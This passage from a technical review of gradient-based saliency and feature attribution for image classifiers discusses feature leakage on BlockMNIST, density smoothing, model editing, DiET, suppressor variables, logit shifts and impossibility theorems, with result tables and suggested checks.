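An older method penalises only $\nabla_x f_y(x)$, the gradient for the labelled class. In the same density model, this penalty smooths the density of images within one class. Yang and colleagues argue that a feature can still have an erratic effect through the logits of the other classes, so they expected leakage to remain.

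Both penalties were tested on MLPs with two hidden layers. The table also includes Softplus (a smooth replacement for the ReLU), a penalty on the curvature of the output, a penalty based on Integrated Gradients, and adversarial training with either PGD or FGSM, a one-step alternative to PGD. The last two columns give accuracy under PGD attacks.

| Training | Leakage score | Accuracy | Attack limited by Euclidean length | Attack limited per pixel |
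|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 3.657 | 99.12% | 73.57% | 0.00% |
| Softplus | 3.533 | 98.52% | 67.95% | 0.02% |
| Curvature penalty | 4.258 | 98.48% | 80.06% | 0.00% |
| Input gradient penalty | 3.461 | 94.56% | 83.46% | 21.14% |
| Integrated Gradients penalty | 3.497 | 92.87% | 82.11% | 22.73% |
| Density smoothing | 2.259 | 93.05% | 85.41% | 29.36% |
| Adversarial, FGSM | 3.324 | 99.02% | 87.48% | 0.00% |
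| Adversarial, PGD | 2.313 | 98.97% | 92.75% | 28.05% |

Density smoothing lowered the MLP's leakage score by 38%, about as much as PGD training, and it can be used without knowing where the signal is. But the smoothed MLP made almost eight times as many errors on ordinary test images as the standard MLP, while PGD training barely reduced accuracy. The trade-off was better for a ResNet18, whose leakage score fell from 4.113 to 3.057 while its accuracy fell from 99.48% to 99.16%.

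Small differences between these scores probably mean little. Yang and colleagues computed their penalty in three ways to avoid numerical overflow. One version, which they presented as an approximation, is exact because the derivative of a difference is the difference of the derivatives. All three should give the same result, apart from rounding and the randomness of training. Yet the MLP's scores ranged from 2.259 to 2.483, and two versions gave 3.057 and 3.408 for the ResNet18. Given that variation, the 0.20 reduction from the input gradient penalty could be due to chance, but the reductions of more than 1.3 from density smoothing and PGD training are probably real.

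The explanation for why the older penalty fails is less convincing than the result. If a network gives the correct class a probability of 0.99, the weighted average is almost the same as $\nabla_x f_y(x)$, so the two penalties nearly coincide. They can differ much only on images that the network classifies with low confidence.

Training can also reduce the density penalty to zero without changing any prediction. Adding the same function of the image to every logit leaves the class probabilities unchanged, and the right function makes the sum of exponentials constant, which makes the penalty zero. This could also lower the leakage score, since the score depends on the logits. The changes in accuracy and robustness show that training did more than add such a function, but the added function may explain some of the drop in the score. Computing the score from the difference between two logits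 would remove the problem, because the added function cancels out.

### Robust networks that still leak

Yang and colleagues conclude that adversarial robustness isn't enough to suppress leakage. Their best evidence comes from convolutional networks. In a ResNet18, the input gradient penalty raised accuracy under the Euclidean attack from 39.46% to 89.69%, but the leakage score fell only from 4.113 to 3.969. A VGG11 also became more robust with this penalty (79.54% to 84.72%), but its leakage score rose from 3.418 to 3.792. The MLP trained with FGSM is weaker evidence, because it misclassified every test image under the per-pixel attack.

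Yang and colleagues varied the exponent $p$ of the norm in the density penalty from 1.2 to 2.8. Smaller values, which favour gradients concentrated on a few pixels, gave less leakage, while larger values gave more robustness and accuracy.

Shah and colleagues, by contrast, found that the null block was dark in the gradient maps of every adversarially trained model they showed. The strength of the training may explain much of the difference. Shah and colleagues used Euclidean budgets of 2 and 4, while Yang and colleagues attacked their networks with a budget of 0.3. Yang and colleagues' networks are more robust than standard ones, but many are not very robust. Even the MLP trained with PGD classified only 28.05% of the images correctly under the per-pixel attack. In the five-position dataset, too, a small budget puts little pressure on the network to stop sharing units between positions.

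The choice of attribution method can't explain all of the disagreement, because Shah and colleagues also found clean Integrated Gradients maps for their robust models. But the score has no fixed scale, so a value of 2.313 may be compatible with a fairly dark null block. Both studies found that PGD training reduces leakage, and the newer one also found that a network can gain robustness in other ways and keep most of its leakage. Measuring both the score and the share of top-ranked pixels on the same networks, over a range of budgets, would show how much robustness is needed to reduce leakage.

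### Editing a trained network

Another approach leaves most of the network unchanged. *Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors* changes the weights of one layer at a time, using pairs of images. Each pair consists of a corrupted sample, which contains a feature the network should ignore, and a cleansed sample, which is the same image without that feature. For photographs of skin lesions, the researchers made cleansed samples by hand, covering coloured patches with skin from elsewhere. For BlockMNIST, a cleansed sample would presumably be a digit with the square erased.

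The method treats a layer as a memory that maps an incoming vector, the key $k$, to an output, the value $v = Wk$. The edit takes a key $k^*$ from the corrupted sample and the desired value $v^*$ from the cleansed one, then changes the weights to

$$W' = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k^*)^{\top}, \qquad C = KK^{\top},$$

where the columns of $K$ are the keys that the layer already handles. The added matrix has rank one, so the method is called rank-one editing. For a purely linear layer, $W'k^* = v^*$ when

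$$\Lambda = \frac{v^* - Wk^*}{k^{*\top} C^{-1} k^*}.$$

The output for any other key $k$ changes by $\Lambda\,(k^{*\top}C^{-1}k)$. If the keys are perpendicular, this change is zero for every key except $k^*$, so the layer stops responding to the unwanted feature and its other outputs stay the same. Real keys overlap, so some side effects remain.

A static version always edits the last feature layer. The dynamic version attributes the difference between the network's outputs on the two images to the features of each layer. It then edits the layer where this attribution is largest along the direction of the edit. It chooses the layer again as the network changes, and stops when the outputs are close enough or accuracy falls by more than a set limit.

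| Network | Cleansed samples | Accuracy | Leakage score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | – | 99.17% | 3.597 |
| Integrated Gradients penalty | – | 94.14% | 3.417 |
| Fine-tuned | 20 | 98.67% | 2.929 |
| Static edit | 1 | 98.97% | 2.655 |
| Dynamic edit | 1 | 99.03% | 2.417 |

With a single cleansed sample, the dynamic edit lowered the leakage score by a third and accuracy by only 0.14 points. Fine-tuning on 20 samples did worse, but it retrained only the last convolutional layer, and retraining more layers might do better. The 0.24 gap between the two edits is about the size of the scatter in Yang and colleagues' scores, so the advantage of choosing the layer dynamically is uncertain on this dataset.

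The score also suits this repair unusually well, because the edit trains a layer to treat the square like an empty area, and the score measures the network's response to the square compared with black. But the network must still recognize digits in that half of other images. In the earlier example of a network whose null block always adds 2 to the score, an edit could remove the 2 without changing the response to a digit there, so the plain gradient might still mark the null block as before.

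The method can't locate the signal, because someone has to decide what to erase. The owner of the boat classifier could erase the water from one photograph and edit the network to ignore it. The edited network's maps would then be little help in judging whether the original had relied on water, since the edit is meant to remove that reliance. It would be more informative to do occlusion by hand, running the original network on the photograph with and without the water to see how much its output depends on the water.

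### Learning to ignore masked pixels

Bhalla, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Discriminative Feature Attributions*, proposed a method that finds the irrelevant pixels itself. An explanation, in their definition, is the smallest mask $m$ of kept pixels that leaves the network's output nearly unchanged:

$$\min_m \|m\|_0 \quad \text{such that} \quad \mathbb{E}_q\, \big\| f(m \odot x + (1-m)\odot q) - f(x) \big\|_1 \le \epsilon .$$

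The count $\|m\|_0$ is the number of kept pixels, and $q$ is the fill, here a uniform colour close to the dataset's average. An ordinary network may react to the fill itself, so Bhalla and colleagues adapt the network as well as the masks. They call the procedure distractor erasure tuning, or DiET:

1. Copy the original network, and start with masks that keep every pixel.
2. With the network fixed, shrink each image's mask while keeping the output on the masked image close to the output on the full one.
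3. Round the masks so that each pixel is either kept or removed.
4. With the masks fixed, train the network to give the same output with and without masking, and to stay close to the original network's outputs on full images.
5. Repeat with smaller masks.

This procedure doesn't require knowing where the signal is. Bhalla and colleagues used that knowledge only to score the results, on two datasets they had built for this purpose. In Hard MNIST, each image has a digit placed at random on a coloured background, with smaller digits and patches of noise as distractors. The other dataset contains chest X-rays, with a barely visible noise patch added at a random place in every image labelled "normal". The original networks were ResNet18s. The X-ray network relied on the patch, since its accuracy fell from 100% to 0% when the researchers moved the patches to the pneumonia images.

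The table shows the overlap score used in the tests with letters and boxes, here computed between the $n$ pixels of the true signal and the top $n$ pixels of the map.

| Method | Hard MNIST | Chest X-ray |
|---|---|---|
| DiET | 0.461 | 0.821 |
| FullGrad | 0.389 | 0.528 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.295 | 0.000 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.252 | 0.045 |
| Input gradient | 0.117 | 0.017 |

FullGrad combines the input gradient with contributions from the network's biases. The plain gradient almost completely missed the patch on the X-rays. Since the patch can appear anywhere, leakage could cause this, but so could noise. An X-ray dataset with the patch always in the same corner would help distinguish the two causes.

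Bhalla and colleagues attribute such failures to networks whose outputs change when the distractor is erased. Their X-ray results don't fit this well. When they masked everything except the true signal, the original network's output probabilities changed by only 0.0032 in total, yet its gradient maps were still nearly useless. Evidently, a network can have large gradients on the distractor even when removing it barely changes the output, much as on BlockMNIST. DiET offers an alternative to gradient explanations, but they did not report gradient maps for the adapted networks, so their work gives no evidence that the gradient itself leaks less.

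Another test used networks trained so that their input gradients always marked the top left corner, with no loss of accuracy. On Hard MNIST, the gradient's overlap with the digit fell to 0.002, while DiET's stayed at 0.454. On the X-rays, DiET's score dropped to 0.631, still far above the rest.

It is harder to show that the masks explain the original network. The adapted networks gave the same prediction as the originals on at least 99.5% of the images in each dataset, but two networks can agree on every image and use different pixels. Tests on the original networks give better evidence. Removing the pixels that DiET ranked lowest generally reduced their accuracy less than removing those that gradient-based methods ranked lowest, so the masks do explain the original networks to some extent. DiET also fits the masks and the network together, so the network could learn to recognise a class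 from a mask's shape, though the high overlap on the X-rays suggests that this wasn't the main effect there.

Redundant clues are a bigger problem. Bhalla and colleagues prove that their method recovers the true signal for an ideal classifier that is robust to the fill, but only if the signal isn't redundant. In most photographs of boats, the hull and the water might each identify the class, and the smallest mask would then keep only one of them. If the original network relied on water, tuning could shift the copy to the more compact hull without changing its output on any ordinary photograph. As with an adversarially trained copy, a neat outline of the hull would then be little evidence about the original network.

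## Is the gradient wrong, or does it answer a different question?

The derivative is correct at the pixels that saliency maps mark in BlockMNIST's null block, because changing those pixels slightly would change the score. Researchers who try to repair saliency maps treat these marks as an error, but whether they are one depends on what people want to learn from the map.

### The argument and the defence

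The case against the gradient has three premises:

1. An explanation of one prediction should mark what drove that prediction.
2. In a BlockMNIST image, the null block did not drive the prediction.
3. A standard model's input gradient marks the null block.

If all three are true, the gradient explains the prediction poorly. The facts are hard to dispute, because the BlockMNIST maps show the marks and blanking the null block leaves almost every prediction unchanged.

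A defender of the gradient can accept those facts but deny that the gradient is an explanation in this sense. It measures how the output would change if the input changed. The null block holds no digit, but drawing one there would change the output, so the gradient's marks in that block reflect something true about the network. They don't necessarily indicate a flaw in the network either, since even the best possible classifier for the noisy five-position data has a large gradient at an empty position.

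Shah and colleagues accept that the marks reflect possible changes to the input. But they reply that people typically use attributions to find the regions that mattered most in a given image, and would mistake a bright null block for one of those regions.

This reply is a convincing criticism of Assumption (A), which can be false even though every derivative is correct. It is less convincing against someone who only wants to know how sensitive the network is.

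### A small change and a drawn digit

The defence has a weakness, because a gradient describes the effect of very small changes and drawing a digit is a large change. Standard and adversarially trained BlockMNIST models both classify digits in either half of the image, so both must be able to respond to a digit drawn where the null block is. But only the standard models' gradients mark the null block, so the marks can't simply mean that a digit there would matter.

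We can calculate this exactly on the five-position dataset by starting with the input that has +1 in the third position and writing −1 into the first, which is empty. The table compares the two networks from the earlier calculations, one with two shared units and one with separate units for each position (with the published weights).

| Network | Score before | Gradient at the empty position | Fall predicted from the gradient | Actual fall |
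|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two shared units | 0.204 | 0.102 | 0.102 | 0.204 |
| Own units for each position | 0.032 | 0 | 0 | 0.032 |

In both networks, the −1 cancels the signal and the score drops to zero. The network with separate units has the cleaner map, but its gradient does not reflect this drop. The unit that detects a −1 in the first position stays off until the value there passes −1/3, so very small changes have no effect.

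For the shared units, the gradient predicts only half of the fall. This is because the negative unit's input is exactly zero, where the slope of a ReLU changes from 0 to 1, and the software uses 0.

A clean map from a robust network is thus a better guide to what is in the image, but not to how adding an object would change the prediction. If we defend the gradient because it shows the effect of drawing in a digit, that defence also counts against the clean maps, which leave this effect out.

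### Sensitivity and contribution

Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, illustrate the difference between sensitivity and contribution with two investments. A linear model predicts the total capital after ten years:

$$C = 1.05\,x_1 + 10\,x_2 .$$

Someone deciding where to put the next dollar should look at the derivatives, 1.05 and 10, and choose the second investment. But if the investor has put \$100,000 into the first and \$1,000 into the second, the first contributes \$105,000 of the final \$115,000 and the second contributes \$10,000. (The paper misprints the \$10,000 as \$1,000.) The first investment therefore ranks higher by contribution, although the model is the same.

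Ancona and colleagues call the derivatives a local attribution and the contributions a global one, where "global" means relative to a baseline, not over a whole dataset. They write that the two tasks "only converge when the model is linear", but their own linear example contradicts this. The contribution methods they compare, including gradient times input, Integrated Gradients and occlusion, do agree with each other in a linear model when the baseline is zero.

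They consider contribution the usual aim of an explanation, and classify Simonyan and colleagues' saliency maps as local. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) also describes those maps as a local sensitivity method. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020), which is about language models, draws the same distinction but confusingly uses "saliency" to mean contribution, which an ordinary saliency map doesn't measure.

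Contribution isn't a single well-defined quantity either, even with a fixed baseline. Let the score be $f(x) = \min(1,\, x_1 + x_2)$ and the input $(1, 1)$. Either coordinate alone is enough for the full score. Setting one to zero leaves the score unchanged, so occlusion gives 0 to each. Integrated Gradients from zero gives ½ to each. The plain gradient is zero for both.

Ancona and colleagues define a property called sensitivity-$n$, which holds if, for every set of $n$ features, their attributions add up to the change in output when all of them are removed. Occluding one feature at a time satisfies it for $n = 1$, and Integrated Gradients satisfies it when $n$ is the total number of features. None of the methods they study can satisfy it for every $n$ unless the model behaves linearly, because one number per feature can't describe how features act together.

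In one MNIST example, Integrated Gradients marked the empty middle of a handwritten zero, but occlusion did not. Deleting pixels in occlusion's ranked order lowered the score faster at first, but after about 20 pixels, deleting them in Integrated Gradients' order had lowered it more. The pixels in the empty middle mattered as a group, even if no single one did.

### Suppressor variables

A map can also mark a feature that the network uses but that carries no information about the label on its own, such as the suppressor variable described earlier. If $x_1 = y + n$ and $x_2 = n$, where $y$ is the label and $n$ is unrelated noise, the gradient of the classifier $x_1 - x_2$ marks both coordinates equally, although $x_2$ alone contains no information about $y$.

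Statisticians have long known this effect from regression. *Simpson's Paradox, Lord's Paradox, and Suppression Effects are the same phenomenon* explains how a variable uncorrelated with the outcome can still improve the fit. According to *The effect of whitening on explanation performance* (2026), background pixels that record the lighting could play this role in photographs. A network could use them to correct for how bright the object looks.

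Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, worked out a more general version of an example that Haufe and colleagues published in 2014. The label is +1 or −1 and appears only in $x_1$. Both features contain Gaussian noise, with standard deviations $s_1$ and $s_2$ and correlation $c$. The weights of the best possible classifier are then in the ratio

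$$w_1 : w_2 = 1 : -\,c\,\frac{s_1}{s_2}.$$

If the two noises are equally strong and have a correlation of 0.8, the gradient at $x_2$ is 80% as large as at $x_1$, although $x_2$ is independent of the label.

Measuring importance by removing features doesn't correct this. In the simple example, deleting $x_2$ leaves the prediction $y + n$, whose expected squared error is the variance of the noise. Shuffling $x_2$ between examples doubles that error. Wilming and colleagues show that both tests also give $x_2$ nonzero importance in the general case. A drop in accuracy after blanking a region is therefore evidence that the network uses the region, but not that the region contains information about the label.

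Haufe and colleagues' remedy for linear models is to replace each weight with the covariance between the feature and the model's output:

$$a_j = \mathrm{Cov}\big(x_j,\, f(x)\big).$$

In the simple example, the output equals $y$, which is independent of $n$, so $x_2$ gets zero. Brain-imaging researchers use this conversion before they interpret a classifier's weights, as in *An Examination of Task‐Evoked fMRI Data Processing in Functional Connectivity*. But it produces a single map for the whole dataset. For the two-unit network on the five-position data, it would give all five positions the same value, so it would remove suppressors but not feature leakage.

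Whether a mark on $x_2$ is an error depends on what the user wants to know. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) distinguishes a feature's influence on the model from its statistical relation to the label, and argues that a feature should count as important only if it has the latter:

$$X_j \text{ is important} \;\Rightarrow\; X_j \not\perp Y ,$$

where the symbol on the right means "is not independent of". *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) adds that a method which credits suppressors can't be used in a straightforward way to check a model against expert knowledge, and can't answer causal questions.

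If the map marks the water, the boat owner can't tell from the map whether the network treats water as a sign of a boat or uses the water's brightness to correct for glare on the hull. The first would be a fault, but the second may not be. A programmer who wants to know what the network computes, however, needs a map that includes the water.

This definition doesn't exclude feature leakage, because it applies to a feature over the whole dataset. Each of the first five coordinates in the five-position data is associated with the label, since it equals the label whenever it isn't zero. A map that marks all five for every input therefore meets the condition. To rule out leakage, a definition has to depend on the individual input, as Srinivas and colleagues' signal mask $m(x)$ does.

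### Logit shifts

A gradient can also mark pixels that have no effect on the class probabilities. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, point out that adding the same function $g(x)$ to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged but adds $\nabla g(x)$, which can be anything, to each logit's gradient.

Suppose a network with two classes gives logits of 2 and 0, so the first class has a probability of 88%. We then change the network so that it adds five times the brightness of a corner pixel to both logits. If that brightness is 0.6, the logits become 5 and 3, and the probability is still 88%. But the derivative of each logit with respect to the corner pixel has risen by 5, enough to make that pixel the brightest point on many gradient maps.

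*A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) shows this on a VGG19 trained on ImageNet. After the alteration, Grad-CAM heatmaps computed from the logits highlighted the upper left corner regardless of the picture, while heatmaps computed from the probabilities stayed the same.

Nobody makes such an alteration in ordinary training. But the training loss depends only on the probabilities, so it is the same for every $g$. That makes it a little surprising that logit gradients look sensible. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that the logits also roughly model what images of each class look like, an idea that Yang and colleagues later used for density smoothing.

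To test this, they trained ResNet18s on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, and made the implied image model more accurate in some networks and less accurate in another. They then deleted the pixels with the smallest gradients and measured classification accuracy, which should fall little if those pixels are unimportant. It fell least for the networks with the better image models and most for the one with the poorer model. The better networks' gradients also identified the standard ResNet18's unimportant pixels better than its own gradients did. So a logit gradient may reflect what the images look like as much as how the network classifies them.

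Srinivas and Fleuret advise against using logit gradients to interpret classifiers, but the evidence from practice is less clear. In *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions*, gradient methods gave quite different results for logits and probabilities, and they located features better when explaining logits.

Logit shifts can't be the whole explanation for the gradient's failures. The gradient of the loss is immune to them, because the added function cancels:

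$$\nabla_x \ell_i = -\nabla_x f_i + \sum_j p_j\, \nabla_x f_j .$$

Even so, standard ResNets' loss gradients failed DiffROAR. The five-position network is an even clearer case because its only score is the log-odds of +1 against −1, so it has no separate logits to shift together. Its gradient is still equally large at all five positions.

Loss gradients have a related weakness. Srinivas and Fleuret add a small, high-frequency sine term, $\epsilon \sin(mx)$, to the loss. With $\epsilon = 0.001$ and $m = 10{,}000$, the loss changes by at most 0.001, but its derivative can change by up to 10. Two networks that classify inputs almost identically can therefore have very different gradients.

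### The impossibility theorems

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) examines what a user can learn from an attribution about a network's behaviour near a given input. In its setup, the user sees only the attribution and has to choose between two descriptions of that behaviour, such as "raising this feature raises the output" and "raising it lowers the output".

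Their main theorem covers attribution methods that are linear and have the completeness property described earlier. They call a method linear if, whenever the network is a sum of functions of single features, each feature gets the attribution that its own function would get alone. Integrated Gradients has both properties. So does SHAP, which averages a feature's effect over many combinations of the other features.

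Let Spec be the probability that the user correctly accepts the first description when it is true, and Sens the probability of correctly choosing the second, each for the least favourable network. For any complete and linear method,

$$\mathrm{Spec} \le 1 - \mathrm{Sens}.$$

Tossing a coin gives ½ for each, which already reaches this limit.

A network with one input pixel shows why. Let the baseline be 0 and the pixel's value 1, and let the output be 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input. Completeness then requires an attribution of 1, whether the output is rising, flat, or falling after a peak when the pixel reaches 1. The proof extends this to many features by showing that for any local behaviour and any attribution value, some network has both. It assumes that the class of networks contains certain piecewise linear functions and that the baseline lies at least partly outside the local neighbourhood.

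The theorem doesn't apply to the plain gradient, because the plain gradient isn't complete. In the one-pixel example, the gradient's sign shows whether the output is rising or falling. Bilodeau and colleagues also state that for small enough changes, the gradient can perfectly distinguish features that affect the output from those that don't, while complete and linear methods can do no better than guessing. As printed, this result fixes one size of change for a whole class of networks. That fails without a limit on how sharply the networks bend, because a network can be flat at the input and steep just beyond it. The claim is sound for a single given network, though it may hold only for very small changes.

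This reverses the conclusion drawn from the saturation example of Sundararajan and colleagues, where the gradient is zero once the output has levelled off. If the question is whether a slight change to the input would matter, zero is the right answer and the attribution of 1 from Integrated Gradients is misleading. The theorems therefore support the gradient only as a measure of sensitivity, and they do not support Assumption (A).

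These are also worst-case results, so ordinary training might not produce the problematic networks. Bilodeau and colleagues ran experiments on five tabular datasets and three image datasets (MNIST, Fashion MNIST and CIFAR-10), with ten networks for each. They changed one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and tested how well attributions predicted the direction of the effect and whether it was large. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to chance almost everywhere. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME, which fits a linear model to outputs near the input, sometimes did much better on the tabular data.

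On images, every method, including the gradient, performed close to chance. This is a problem for the defence, because a gradient is supposed to describe the effect of small changes to single pixels. Limited numerical precision may be part of the reason, since changes below 1% sometimes left the computed outputs the same. The experiments also sampled ten single pixels, whereas people usually look at whole bright regions.

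Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding on the question first and then running the network on altered inputs. Suppose the output can't change faster than $L$ per unit of a feature, and the user wants to detect a change of at least $\epsilon$ within a distance $\delta$. With $n$ random trials, the probability of detecting it is

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\epsilon}{L\delta}\right)^{n},$$

and a feature with no effect never causes a false alarm. For $L = 1$, $\epsilon = 0.01$ and $\delta = 0.05$, five trials give 92%. But the cost grows exponentially with the number of features. Checking ten watermark pixels together takes roughly 20,000 trials, so for larger regions a user has to pick a few meaningful changes instead.

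### What a reader may infer, and how to check

A reader can infer from a plain gradient map that the differentiated output would respond to very slight changes in a bright patch and would respond less to such changes in a dark one. The map doesn't show what the network relied on or what a large change would do.

Some simple experiments can narrow down why a patch is bright. The table gives the results one would expect in clear cases.

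| Reason for the bright patch | Blank the patch | Move the object elsewhere | Retrain with the object always in one place |
|---|---|---|---|
| The object is there and the network uses it | The prediction weakens | The mark moves with the object | The object stays bright |
| Feature leakage | Little change | The old place stays bright | Places that never hold the object go dark |
| A suppressor | Accuracy falls over many images | The mark may stay where it is | The mark probably remains |
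| Noise from pooling or striding | Little change | The grain remains | The grain remains |

Blanking is the easiest check, but it can mislead. Srinivas and Fleuret recommend measuring the change in probability or accuracy rather than in a logit, because a logit can change without affecting the prediction. The difference between the top two logits also works, and it doesn't level off when the probability is close to 100%. Trying several fills helps too, because the network may react to the fill itself. If nothing changes, the blanked region may still matter, because the image may contain other evidence that is enough on its own. If the hull and the water in a photograph would each be enough, the owner has to blank them separately and then together.

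Moving an object tests whether the gradient map depends on what is in a place or only on what could be there. In a picture of a boat on water, for example, one could move the boat to the other side and fill the gap with water. If the network still recognises the boat but the map stays just as bright where the boat used to be, the brightness there doesn't depend on the boat being there. This test alone can't show whether the cause is leakage, noise or the network's reliance on the water.

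Of the checks in the table, only retraining separates leakage from noise, and it takes the most computation. It follows Shah and colleagues' comparison of BlockMNIST with BlockMNIST-Top. For photographs, one could crop every training image so that the object is in the same position, though this also changes the backgrounds. Because retraining produces a second network, it can identify the likely cause of the marks but can't show what the first network used in a particular picture.

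If blanking a region weakens the network's predictions, training a new classifier on that region alone can show whether the region is a suppressor. If the new classifier does no better than guessing, the original network is probably using the region to interpret other parts of the image.
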